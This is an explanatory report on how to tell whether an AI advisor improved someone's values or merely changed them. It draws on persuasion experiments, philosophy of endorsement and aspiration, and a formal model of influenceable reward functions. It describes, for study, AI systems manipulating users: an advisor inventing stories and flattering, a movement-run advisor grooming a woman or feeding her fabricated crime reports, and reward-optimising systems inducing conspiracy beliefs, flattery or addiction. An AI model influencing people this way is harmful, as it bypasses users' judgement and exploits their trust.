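# How to tell whether an AI advisor improved someone's values or merely changed them

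## What it means for an advisor to change someone's values

People bring moral questions to general-purpose chatbots. Among the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisors, 45% asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. Most participants were heavy chatbot users, so the share who ask this often may be lower in the wider population. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examines discussions in which some users describe thinking through ethical dilemmas and the purpose of their lives with an AI system, while others doubt that such systems should have any part in shaping moral or religious belief.

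In this report, an AI advisor is any AI system that a person consults about what to do or what to care about. Someone who consults one for long enough may come to care about different things. It is hard to tell whether that person's values have improved or merely changed.

### Ana and Ben

Two hypothetical people, Ana and Ben, talk their decisions over with the same kind of AI advisor. Ana used to eat meat and give part of her income to her parish and to relatives who were short of money. After a year with the advisor, she has stopped eating meat and gives to strangers in countries she has never visited. Ben changed in the opposite direction. He used to be a vegetarian who gave to distant strangers, and he now eats meat and supports his family and his parish. Both are content with how they changed.

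The experiments closest to this ran for weeks, not a year, but they moved people in opposite directions. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 124 people one of two chatbots. One argued from deontology, the view that morality means following universal rules, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with their chatbot and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them once more alone. The researchers used the pattern of answers to estimate each person's deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately. Each chatbot strengthened the inclination that matched its principles and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups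 differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot try to make the same people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. The 53 participants rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Among the 26 people with complete data in both directions, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where the chatbot urged strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 where it urged leniency. Both shifts were still present two weeks later. Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, extreme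 ratings might have moved that way without it. Ratings in the comparison cases, which participants discussed with a neutral chatbot, stayed flat, but their average started near the middle, so they would not reveal such a drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule it out. Participants found the persuading and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing, which suggests indirectly that they did not notice the persuasion.

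Persuasion can also affect how much people give. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked with either an AI system or a professional fundraiser, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised more than the fundraisers did, by 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. This is a change in what people did with £1 on one occasion. To tell whether their values also changed, we need to define what counts as a change in values.

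### Values, wants and beliefs

A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges what matters. In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) distinguishes values from other mental states by two features. Values hold across situations, and each person ranks them by importance. A want, such as Ana's desire for fish at supper, passes with the occasion. A factual belief, such as the belief that a certain sum buys a certain number of mosquito nets, is about how things are and can be tested against evidence.

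The ranking matters in Ana's case because she could have changed without adopting any new value. Schwartz's list of ten basic values includes benevolence (roughly, care for the people close to you), universalism (care for everyone and for nature) and tradition. Ana may have held all three before and after, and on this reading their order changed.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give an example that distinguishes damage to beliefs, value judgements and actions. Someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An advisor might mislead him into believing that the forest is degraded scrubland, which corrupts a belief but leaves his standards alone. It might press him, without his noticing, into the view that economic needs override the protection of nature, which damages his value judgement. Or it might draft a public comment for him that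 misstates his position, so that his action is distorted even though he knows the facts and what he cares about. Any of the three could reverse what he does about the forest.

The same researchers rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They rated that potential severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. This rate is little evidence about Ana and Ben, because privacy rules limited the researchers to single transcripts, and a change that builds up over a year of ordinary conversations may not be visible in any one of them.

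By this definition, some of the lasting shift in the two chatbot experiments could be something other than a change in values. Participants in both judged the same cases they had discussed, so they could have been remembering their verdicts on those cases rather than applying a new standard. Lyu and colleagues address this in their second experiment, where the shift carried over into how people evaluated social and political policies. The evidence from Teng and colleagues is weaker because ratings of how severely the wrongdoer should be punished moved little and inconsistently.

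### Learning and genuine value change

Even a lasting change in what someone prefers may leave their values unchanged. A preference ranks one option over another, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) models how people construct that ranking in three steps. A person evaluates the options under several concepts, such as kindness, fairness or health, then weighs those evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. Ana now prefers the distant charity to the parish roof, but that preference alone does not show which step had a different result. Much work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, nonetheless treats a person's preferences as an adequate stand-in for their values.

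Someone may start sending money abroad because the advisor showed her that it arrives, when she used to think it never did. She is then applying the same standard to a new fact. In *Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) gives a simpler example. Someone who likes chocolates believes there are some in a yellow box, and loses interest in the box on finding it empty. Their liking for chocolates hasn't changed.

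Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preference changes that come from learning or reflection from what they call genuine value change. When preferences change through learning or reflection, an AI system can aim for what the person would prefer if they knew more or thought harder. Genuine value change comes about through drift, an act of will, a transforming experience, or adaptation to circumstances that may be oppressive or addictive. The new preferences are then no better informed and no more rational than the old ones, so asking what the person would want if they knew more gives no guidance.

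We can roughly test for this distinction by imagining Ana as she was a year ago, then giving her every fact she has since picked up and time to think it over, while holding fixed how much weight she puts on each thing she cares about. Any change in her views that this produces is learning, and any remaining difference from her views today is value change. Giving up meat was learning if she had always minded the suffering of animals but didn't know how pigs live on large farms, and value change if she already knew how they live and came to mind it.

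The procedure does not give a clear answer when values change through reflection. Ammann counts any substantive change that could have gone another way as genuine value change. She includes refinements, such as when a woman who took honesty to mean not saying false things comes to think it also rules out misleading people without a literal lie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could classify the same case as reflection. Suppose the advisor asked Ana why suffering should count for less when it is far away, and she found she had no answer. A supporter will say that she thought harder about what she already believed. A critic will say that loyalty to a parish never rested on an argument, so the lack of one was no reason to give it up. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how much her old values already supported the new ones, which Ana herself may not know.

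Someone's values can also improve without their learning any new fact, as may happen when a person becomes kinder. From here on, this report uses "genuine value change" in the narrower sense that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give it. A test of improvement is hardest to find for changes of this kind.

### Improvement, drift and manipulation

An improvement is a change that makes a person's values better by some standard that one can state and defend. Drift is a change that nobody intended and that no such standard favours. For example, the advisor's training might have given it a slight habit of mentioning distant strangers, which its makers never intended. If Ana's priorities shifted only because of that habit, she drifted. (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list drift without defining it; the sense here is stricter.) Manipulation is influence that changes a person by bypassing or exploiting their judgement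 instead of engaging it, though philosophers disagree about what exactly makes influence manipulative.

A change in values can be both an improvement and manipulation, because improvement concerns the values a person ends up with and manipulation concerns how they came to hold them. Some changes are not improvement, manipulation or drift. For example, a person may set out to love opera, succeed, and be no better or worse for it.

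Cases on which nearly everyone agrees show that a good change in someone's values can come from an illegitimate process. Suppose a man despises the immigrants in his town and asks his advisor whether they deserve it. The advisor answers truthfully and asks how he would judge the same conduct in his cousins, and over some months he loses his contempt. Both the result and the process are good. Now suppose the advisor had instead invented a story about an immigrant who drowned saving a local child, and flattered the man every time he softened. The advisor would have tricked him into the same decent attitude.

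A person can also acquire this contempt through either a fair or an unfair process. In one case, a woman without it asks for the best arguments for and against putting her own people first. The advisor sets out both sides accurately and she takes her time, but she reasons badly and comes to despise her neighbours. The error is in her own judgement, which nobody bypassed. In the last case, a political movement runs the advisor and feeds her fabricated crime reports late at night, when she is tired and frightened, until she comes to despise her neighbours. So either kind of process can produce good or bad values. A fair process may still make a good result more likely, in which case it would be evidence of a good result but not a guarantee.

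### Why nobody can simply check the new values

Those four cases depend on agreement about contempt for immigrants, but no such agreement exists for Ana and Ben. A friend who thinks that a life counts the same wherever it is lived will say that Ana's values improved and Ben's got worse, while Ben's priest may say the reverse. Each of them judges the change using the weights that are in dispute. A larger panel of judges does not help much, because its vote mostly reflects which weights are common among its members.

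We also can't ask the person whether their values improved without first deciding which version of the person to ask. Ana before the year and Ana after it might well disagree about whether it did her good. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew raises this problem about choices such as whether to adopt a child or emigrate, which may change the values the person would use to judge the choice. He proposes treating the chooser as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values.

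Ana went from values that favour family and parish to values that favour distant strangers and animals, and Ben went the other way. If one standard ranks values for everybody, at most one of them improved. Both can have improved if the standard is relative to the person, so that Ana's new values suit her and Ben's suit him. A test that both of them pass therefore either relies on a relative standard, which its defenders ought to say openly, or measures something other than improvement.

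Advisors can't avoid this problem by preventing all change in people's values, because that policy is not neutral. Had both advisors followed it, Ana would still hold *F* and Ben would still hold *D*. If either position is better than the other by a common standard, the policy would have kept one of them in the worse position. Sharma and colleagues lean some way toward leaving values alone. They hold that each person must discover their own values, and that an AI system which substitutes its judgements for the user's risks taking power from that user, however good its intentions. Their objection is to substitution, so it leaves room for people to change their minds.

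A rule against changing people's values would also be hard to follow. Ammann points out that people keep encountering situations on which they have no settled view, and that forming a view on something really new already changes their values. There is a decent case for caution when an advisor talks to millions of people and nobody can tell which changes are improvements. A shift across all of them may be hard to reverse, and a rule against shifting people gives manipulators fewer opportunities. But following the rule for these reasons means leaving some mistakes uncorrected for the sake of safety, and that tradeoff has to be weighed like any other.

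### Realism, anti-realism and the strength of evidence

Whether there is a common standard depends partly on whether moral realism is right. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or would think. If so, there may be a fact about how much a stranger's hunger matters compared with a cousin's, and Ana or Ben may have moved closer to it. Moral anti-realists deny that any moral claims are true in this way, and they disagree widely about what, if anything, "better values" can then mean. For a realist, passing a test such as informed approval is at most a sign that someone's values have improved, whereas some anti-realists would say that improving just means passing such a test.

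The likelihood ratio measures how strong a sign is. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90 in 100 people whose values improved would be content, and 75 in 100 of those whose values did not. If Ana is content, the likelihood ratio for the claim that her values improved is 90/75, or 1.2. To update, one multiplies the prior odds by the ratio, so someone who started at even odds should now be at 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 55%. Ben is content as well. If exactly one of the two improved, the probability that both are content is 0.90 × 0.75 whichever of them it was, so the ratio between the two possibilities is 1 and their contentment doesn't help show which one improved. An anti-realist can do the same arithmetic once someone has specified what standard "improved" refers to.

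People have proposed several tests for whether an advisor improved someone's values or merely changed them. One is whether the person approves of the change, or would approve under better conditions. Another is whether the influence was legitimate, including whether the person followed the advisor's reasons or only its recommendation. Others are whether the person became better informed and more consistent, whether the change corrected an identifiable error, and whether independently trained advisors agree.

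## Whether the person approves of the change

By the simplest test, a change in someone's values is an improvement if that person approves of it. Ana and Ben are both content with how they changed, so both changes pass. A quick yes at the end of a conversation is a poor kind of approval, so defenders of the test usually ask for reflective endorsement, which means that people approve of their values after thinking about them and how they came to hold them. The idea comes mostly from the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard, though neither was trying to measure improvement.

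### Frankfurt and Korsgaard on endorsement

Frankfurt starts from the idea that people have desires about their desires. Sider defines the terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as Ana's old desire to eat ham. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that actually moves them to act, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire be one's will. Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton, because it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

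Suppose two addicts crave the same drug and both take it. The unwilling addict wishes that the craving did not move him, while the willing addict is glad that it does and so, on Frankfurt's view, identifies with his desire. If the unwilling addict gave up the struggle and became a willing one, he would approve of his craving, but few people would say that his values had improved.

Frankfurt could accept this, because his question was different. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's early articles are about when a desire is a person's own, which is a condition of judging that person morally. The later ones, Scanlon says, describe something closer to an ideal of psychic health, in which people identify wholeheartedly with some of their desires. Someone can own their desires wholeheartedly and still have bad values. An advisor could influence second-order desires as well as first-order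 ones, so the second-order desires are not an independent check on its influence.

Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can step back from what they are inclined to do. Ana can notice that she wants to help her cousin and ask whether that desire is really a reason to help him. For Korsgaard, a desire gives someone a reason to act if it survives this questioning. She does not think the questioning detects an independent moral fact that the desire matches.

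It is hard to say where the questioning should stop. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer who finds a late will in which a rich client leaves his money to a worthless nephew instead of to medical research. The lawyer would hate herself for destroying it. But she believes people disapprove of such acts only because they usually do harm, and this one would do good in secret. She stops trusting her disapproval and is inclined to do whatever is most useful. Yet she could question her attachment to usefulness in the same way. Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, raises the general problem by asking Korsgaard how the reflective self determines what its reasons are.

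Korsgaard's answer relies on what she calls practical identity, a description under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living. A woman who sees herself first as a member of her family and parish will endorse different desires from one who sees herself first as a member of a community of all rational beings. So an advisor that changes how Ana sees herself also changes what she will endorse. Korsgaard argues that everyone has obligations to humanity as such and to other living things, which would limit what a person can endorse on reflection. But she leaves open exactly which obligations these are and how to weigh them when they conflict, and Ana and Ben disagree about the weighing.

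### Three versions of the test

The test also has to specify when the person approves. We can describe the change beforehand and ask whether they would welcome it, or we can ask whether they approve once the new values have settled. A stricter version requires approval at both times.

A year ago, Ana would probably have been dismayed to hear that she would stop paying towards the parish roof and send the money to people she would never meet. Ben would probably have been just as dismayed to hear that he would end up eating meat and giving to his parish. Both now approve of how they changed. They both improved if the test is approval afterwards, but neither did if the test is approval beforehand or the strict version.

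None of the three versions of the test distinguishes Ana from Ben. Ana and Ben each judge by their own values, and their changes are mirror images, so the test gives the same result for both. It is therefore useful only to someone who thinks improvement is relative to the person.

### Approval beforehand

Approval beforehand works well as a test when someone already wants to be different. Suppose Ana had long wished she cared more about animals, and asked her advisor to help. Callard (2018) calls this self-cultivation in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*. A person creates in herself a preference whose worth she already appreciates, as when someone who wants to be healthier joins a gym hoping to come to like exercise.

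Callard argues that endorsement cannot produce a really new value. Suppose Ana values only family, parish and honesty. If she asks whether family matters while she still cares about it, her answer assumes that it does. If she sets family aside and asks whether someone who valued only parish and honesty should value it too, she learns about someone other than herself. She could instead check how well her values fit together and conclude that she ought to care about strangers, but that judgment would not by itself make her care about them.

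Callard generalizes the problem by adapting a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Ana's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If they don't follow, her old values gave her no reason to adopt them, and it is hard to see how the change was her own doing. Approval beforehand can be used to judge changes that follow from old values, which include much of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call learning or reflection. It is of little use for judging genuine value change, because the person's old values give her no grounds to approve it.

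The old self may also know too little to reject the change. The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, which people cannot fully imagine beforehand and which change what they care about. One of her main examples is becoming a parent. Someone who has never had a child can read about parenthood and talk to parents, but on Paul's view she still cannot know what having her own child would be like, and her preferences may change once she has one. If Ana's change was like this, her old self was dismayed partly because she didn't know what it is like to feel that a stranger's hunger matters as much as a cousin's. Ben could make the same argument about belonging to a parish.

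Paul's point is a good reason not to let the old self veto every change, because it weakens a refusal as evidence against a change. But it is not evidence for any particular change. A cult recruiter can also tell people that they will understand once they have joined.

Asking the old self to approve of something less specific doesn't fix the test, because a description vague enough for the old self to accept also covers outcomes that nobody would call improvements. Ana might have welcomed a year of thinking hard about what she owes other people, but so might Ben, and so might the woman who asked for both sides of an argument, reasoned badly and came to despise her neighbours.

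### Approval afterwards

Ana now knows what it is like to live by her new values, so Paul's problem no longer applies to her. But she also uses those values to judge the change. If an advisor leads her to give more weight to strangers, she will see the past year as the one in which she began to help the people who needed it most. This can happen without the advisor flattering her or hiding anything.

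A manipulator benefits from the same effect. The woman whom a political movement frightened into contempt with fake crime reports may be grateful to it for showing her the truth, and the more completely it changed her, the more grateful she is likely to be. Reflective endorsement helps somewhat, because it requires her to think about how she came by the contempt, and she may withdraw her approval when she learns that the reports were false. But she may instead keep the contempt and decide that a few lies were justified. The man who lost his contempt because of an invented story could likewise be glad that someone invented it.

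Sharma and colleagues have evidence on whether people disapprove of this sort of harm when it happens to them. They say a conversation has "value judgement distortion potential" when the user hands moral judgements over to the AI system, so that its values could override the user's. Severe cases were rare, though they occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. In the conversations rated moderate or severe, users nearly always asked for the AI's verdicts, for example by asking whether they were in the wrong, and they rarely pushed back.

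To study approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline, whether the potential distortion was of beliefs, value judgements or actions. This suggests that the distorting parts did not bother users much, but it does not show that users liked them, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer.

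Companies also use people's preferences to train AI systems, so a bias in approval could make advisors worse. Sharma and colleagues tested for this using a preference model, which scores possible answers so that training can favour the higher-scoring ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out answers that take judgement away from the user, and picked the answers that the model scored highest. This changed the share of such answers little, so in this test the preference model neither strongly encouraged the behaviour nor filtered it out.

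The ratings diverged when conversations contained signs of actual harm. Approval stayed above the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs. In the main sample of 1.5 million conversations, most users harmed this way kept believing what the AI system had confirmed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Approval was far below the baseline when users had acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a message drafted by the AI system to a relative, a former partner or someone they were dating, and regretted it. The researchers illustrate this regret in their summaries with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users were disowning messages they had sent, which is different from disowning a value they had come to hold.

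Approval was also far below the baseline for actual harm to value judgements, but this result deserves little weight. Sharma and colleagues found no such harm in the main sample, and they had no confirmed example to test whether their classifier, the AI model that labelled the conversations, could recognise it. The signs of harm to value judgements and actions also often include expressions of regret, so the low ratings are partly a result of the method. The more useful result is that approval stayed high where people had not noticed anything wrong. Someone who has fully taken on a manipulator's values may likewise notice nothing wrong and approve of the change.

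Some of the approval for flagged conversations may have been deserved, because the coding rules treat a confident moral verdict from the AI system as a risk even if the verdict is right. In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants to study art, but their parents want them to study engineering. If the AI system firmly tells the user that the parents are right, that answer alone is enough for a moderate rating. The rules do not count it as value judgement distortion if the AI system only agrees with a value judgement the user already holds.

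These rules could give odd results for the man who despises the immigrants in his town. An advisor that kept telling him plainly that his contempt was wrong, and persuaded him, could receive a moderate or severe rating, while one that only agreed with him would not, provided it added no verdicts or false claims of its own. The rules are reasonable if the aim is to find conversations in which people hand over their judgement. But the flagged conversations could include some that improved the person's values, and some thumbs-up may have come from people grateful for good advice.

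Discontent may still be more informative than contentment. On the made-up figures used earlier, contentment had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 in favour of improvement. On the same figures, 10 in 100 people whose values improved are discontented, compared with 25 in 100 of the rest. Discontent therefore has a ratio of 0.4, which would lower the probability of improvement from 50% to about 29%. But if skilled manipulation raised contentment among the people who did not improve from 75 to 89 in 100, the ratios would be about 1.01 for contentment and 0.91 for discontent, and neither would be much evidence either way.

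### Approval by both selves

Requiring approval from both selves looks safer, since a manipulator would have to satisfy the person he has not yet changed. But it also rules out many changes that most people would call growth. The man in the earlier example lost his contempt for immigrants because an honest advisor asked how he would judge the same conduct in his cousins. Before those conversations, his contempt would have made him refuse to become someone who respected immigrants. The strict test therefore lets a fault block its own correction. Someone who was raised to believe that wives must obey their husbands and later rejected the idea could fail the test in the same way.

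A person's earlier and later selves can also both approve of a change for the worse. Suppose another man looks down on immigrants but sometimes feels sorry for them, and asks his advisor to help him stop feeling sorry. The advisor succeeds. The man wanted the change beforehand and is pleased with it afterwards, so it passes the strict test even though it made him more callous.

The result can also depend on how far apart in time the two selves are. Ana's values may have shifted a little each week, and she may have approved of each change both before and after it. Each weekly change would then pass the strict test, even though at the start of the year she would have refused the whole change. Researchers have built formal models that weigh the two selves against each other instead of giving each a veto, but someone still has to choose the weights.

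### Aspirants and people who are being groomed

Callard describes how a change can be a person's own even though the person could not have approved of it at the start. She calls this aspiration, the work of coming to care about something whose value one does not yet fully grasp. One of her examples is a student who wants to love music more than she does and may need a reward, such as chocolate, to keep listening. The student cannot yet say what is good about the music because she is still learning to hear it.

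The student's reason for listening is what Callard calls a proleptic reason. She can appreciate one side of it now, perhaps the chocolate, but will fully see the other only once she has learned to love the music. According to *Proleptic Reasons*, someone acting on such a reason knows that her appreciation of the value is defective and feels the need to improve it. Callard's aspirant keeps working throughout the change, rather than making one big decision to become a different person. *Aspiration*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that philosophers who write about transformative experience tend to assume that someone decides to be changed and that the transformation then runs its own course.

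Callard answers Strawson's dilemma by reversing its assumption that the old self has authority over the new one. In her account, the aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become and measures her present efforts against that person's values. Her present desires still cause what she does, and the future self only sets the standard by which those desires succeed or fail, so the account does not require the future to cause the past.

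On Callard's account, Ana could be an aspirant even if she would not have approved of the change beforehand. Perhaps she felt that her concern for people far away was lacking, but could not say what a fuller concern would be like. She read about their lives, gave a little, noticed how little she felt, and asked the advisor to help her understand what she was missing. Ben could be an aspirant too, if he had felt that his concern for mankind left him distant from his own relatives. But if Ana's priorities changed only because the advisor had a slight habit of mentioning distant strangers, she was not an aspirant, because she never sensed that anything was missing and did no work to find it. Callard's account therefore helps somewhat to separate aspiration from drift.

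But it may exclude too many people. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review of Callard's book, accepts that she has identified something real but objects that her aspirants seem to have only intellectual respect for what they pursue and no desire to do it. Plenty of people come to love music because they enjoy it and want more, without first noticing a defect in themselves. If Ana grew fond of people abroad by reading their letters, it would be strange to hold her enjoyment against her.

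Grooming is a harder case for Callard. To groom someone is to win their trust and lead them, step by step, to want what serves the groomer. Suppose the political movement had groomed the woman instead of frightening her. Its advisor tells her that her kindness to newcomers is shallow and that she has yet to learn a deeper loyalty to her own people. She believes it, reads what it recommends, practises turning down requests for help, and is ashamed when pity returns. She knows she does not yet fully grasp this loyalty, works hard to acquire it, and admires the hardened person she hopes to become. To her, this could feel just like aspiration.

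Her dependence on the movement doesn't distinguish her from an aspirant either. Callard, quoted in DemystifySci's *become your future self*, describes aspirants as "characteristically needy people" who see that their own conceptions of value are insufficient. A groomer looks for this kind of need, and can create it by persuading someone that her present values are inadequate. Callard requires parents, teachers and other helpers to assist the person's own work without doing it for her. But the woman did much of the work herself, and the movement still chose where it would lead.

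Measuring her against the person she was trying to become doesn't help either. Every step away from pity was progress by the hardened woman's standards, just as every hour of listening was progress by the music lover's. Callard describes aspiration as a way of learning values, which suggests that there is something of value to learn. Most people think this is true of music and false of contempt for one's neighbours. They know this because they already have a view about contempt, but they have no agreed view about the choice between a parish and strangers abroad.

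## A formal model of whose preferences should judge

An advisor that can change what someone cares about can also change how that person will later judge the advice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically and uses the model to compare eight notions of alignment, each of which is a rule about whose preferences count when a person's preferences change.

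### From fixed preferences to changing ones

A Markov decision process is a standard model of a system that acts step by step. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward function, which gives every step a score. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon is the number of steps whose scores are added up. The best policy has the highest expected total score. For an AI advisor, an action might be a message, and the state might include the parts of the user's life that the message is about.

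The reward function here represents what the person wants, and it never changes. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process drops that assumption by adding a set of preference states, each with its own reward function. An action can now change the person's preference state as well as the world. Carroll and colleagues call these "cognitive states" because they include preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else in the person that affects how they rate what the system does.

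Each reward function scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different preference state. For example, the reward function for Ana as she was a year ago scores what the advisor tells her today. Its scores are those that the best available method of learning preferences would produce for a person in the corresponding state. They may be mistaken, and the reward functions for two states may rank different policies as best.

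### An example with numbers

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system chooses at each step between showing a user conspiracy theories and doing nothing. The user is a conspiracy theorist after any step in which it shows them, and in his natural state after any step in which it does nothing. In his natural state, he gives a score of −100 to each step in which the system shows him the theories and 10 to each step in which it does nothing. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them 100 and −100 respectively.

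Suppose he starts in his natural state and the horizon is three steps. The totals for two policies depend on which preferences do the scoring:

| Preferences that score the steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Those he starts with | −300 | 30 |
| Those he ends with | 300 | 30 |
| Those he holds at each step | 100 | 30 |

The total of 100 is −100 for the first showing, which he still hates, plus 100 for each of the other two. The best policy is therefore to leave him alone if we judge by his initial preferences, and to turn him into a conspiracy theorist under either of the other rules.

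Judging by his initial preferences protects him only because he started out sceptical. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy would keep him one, and if he began to have doubts, it would turn him back into one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

A system that serves someone's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would come to hate the life once he lived it. A system that serves his initial preferences would urge him to become a poet and to remain one, however miserable he became.

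Scoring each step by the preferences held at the time assumes that a point from one self is worth the same as a point from another. Another of the paper's examples shows how this can fail. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before being influenced, and at 25 and 20 afterwards. Both selves prefer inaction at every step. Over three steps, constant inaction earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The best policy by this rule does what neither self wants, because the influenced self scores both actions higher.

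### The eight notions compared

The three rules in the example are called initial, final and real-time reward. The table lists them with the other five. Some entries in the last column follow from the definitions but are not on Carroll and colleagues' list of weaknesses.

| Notion | What it optimises | Bad influence it permits | Good change it forbids or passes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Total score, using the preferences held at each step | Making the person easier to please, if the horizon is long enough to repay the cost | Growth that leaves the person harder to please |
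| Final reward | Total score, using the preferences held at the end | Any change that produces an approving final self, even in one step | Growth that makes the person judge the whole course harshly |
| Initial reward | Total score, using the preferences held at the start | Entrenching bad preferences, or pushing someone into a life they come to hate | A change of mind that the starting self scores badly |
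| Natural shifts reward | Total score, using the preferences the person would have had without the system | Whatever those preferences favour, including harmful changes | Improvement beyond what would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only with policies that leave preferences to move as they would have without the system | None by that baseline, though harmful changes already under way continue | Every improvement that the system could cause |
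| Myopic reward | The score of the next step alone, using current preferences | Influence that pays at once, such as flattery | Growth that costs something before it pays |
| Privileged reward | Total score, using one reward function chosen in advance | Whatever that function favours, if the choice was wrong | Any change that function scores badly |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every self scores at least as high as inaction, and that cannot be bettered for one self without loss to another | Dubious means, if every self scores the policy above inaction | Any policy that even one self scores below inaction |

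Carroll and colleagues conclude that each notion either leads to unwanted influence in some settings or is so cautious that inaction is often the only policy it allows. They base this on small invented examples. One example is enough to show that a notion is unsafe in general, but not how often a real advisor following it would do harm. The researchers also acknowledge that they used their own judgement to decide which policies count as harmful. Still, the notions fail even though the examples assume that the system knows every preference state and how each action changes it, which is much more than a real advisor would know.

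Some existing training methods resemble these notions. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time is similar to using real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people read and compare answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. This resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because people judge an answer after it has influenced them. If each whole answer counts as one step, it resembles myopic reward. These comparisons depend on strong simplifications, such as assuming that the system can tell a person's preference state from what it observes, but they offer one explanation of why such training can produce flattery.

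### How far ahead the system plans

A natural remedy is to stop the system from planning far ahead. In the conspiracy example, inaction earns more real-time reward than influence over a horizon of one step (10 against −100) or two (20 against 0). From three steps on, influence earns more, and its lead grows by 90 with each step. A short horizon can also rule out some influence altogether, because winning someone's trust and then using it takes time.

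Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases, in which the person's preferences can switch only once and nothing is random. If the person's average score per step after the switch can exceed the best average available without it, then under real-time reward and with a long enough horizon, every optimal policy causes the switch.

But a short horizon can also leave out the later harm from influence. Clickbait, a headline or thumbnail that promises more than it delivers, gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, but may not if it plans further ahead. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon could make it worthwhile for the system to get users addicted, which takes more time.

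Lengthening the planning horizon and shortening it may both be unsafe. In one of the paper's examples, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

A system's horizon can also be hard to determine. Suppose a company trains a system to choose only the next video, picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and repeatedly retrains it on the results. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that planned the whole session. An advisor trained this way on whether users come back next month could behave as if it planned a month ahead.

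### Comparing with change that would have happened anyway

Ana's priorities might have changed during the year even if she had never consulted an advisor. To allow for this, Carroll and colleagues compare the system's policy with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing. They use the term "natural reward evolution" for how preferences would change under inaction. A policy influences someone if it makes any sequence of preference states more or less likely than inaction would.

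This definition covers side effects as well as deliberate influence. If the advisor's slight habit of mentioning distant strangers shifted Ana's priorities, the advisor influenced her, even though nobody intended it. The comparison can therefore show that the advisor made a difference, but not whether the difference was good.

Natural shifts reward uses the baseline to choose the judges. Suppose that without the advisor, Ana would have had an 80% chance of keeping her old priorities and a 20% chance of coming to favour strangers. Each step's score would then be a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on how Ana would rate it with her old priorities and 20% on how she would rate it if she favoured strangers. The rule only determines who scores the result, so the advisor can still change her. The would-be poet would have kept his ambition if left alone, so his ambitious self does the judging,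 and the system still pushes him into a life he hates.

Constrained real-time reward stops the advisor from changing Ana, but it is too strict. Preference states include beliefs, so telling her something new about how pigs live on large farms could count as influence, and the rule would forbid it. Carroll and colleagues think that changes in belief generally shouldn't count as changes in reward, but they doubt that current preference-learning methods can separate the two. If those methods can't, the rule would treat what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call learning the same way as genuine value change.

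The choice of baseline is also partly arbitrary. Researchers studying how social media platforms amplify content have compared a platform's recommendations with posts in chronological order, random recommendations, another recommender system and no platform at all. For Ana, the alternative might be no advice, an advisor that answers only factual questions, or more conversations with her priest. The same advisor's influence could look large or small depending on which baseline is used.

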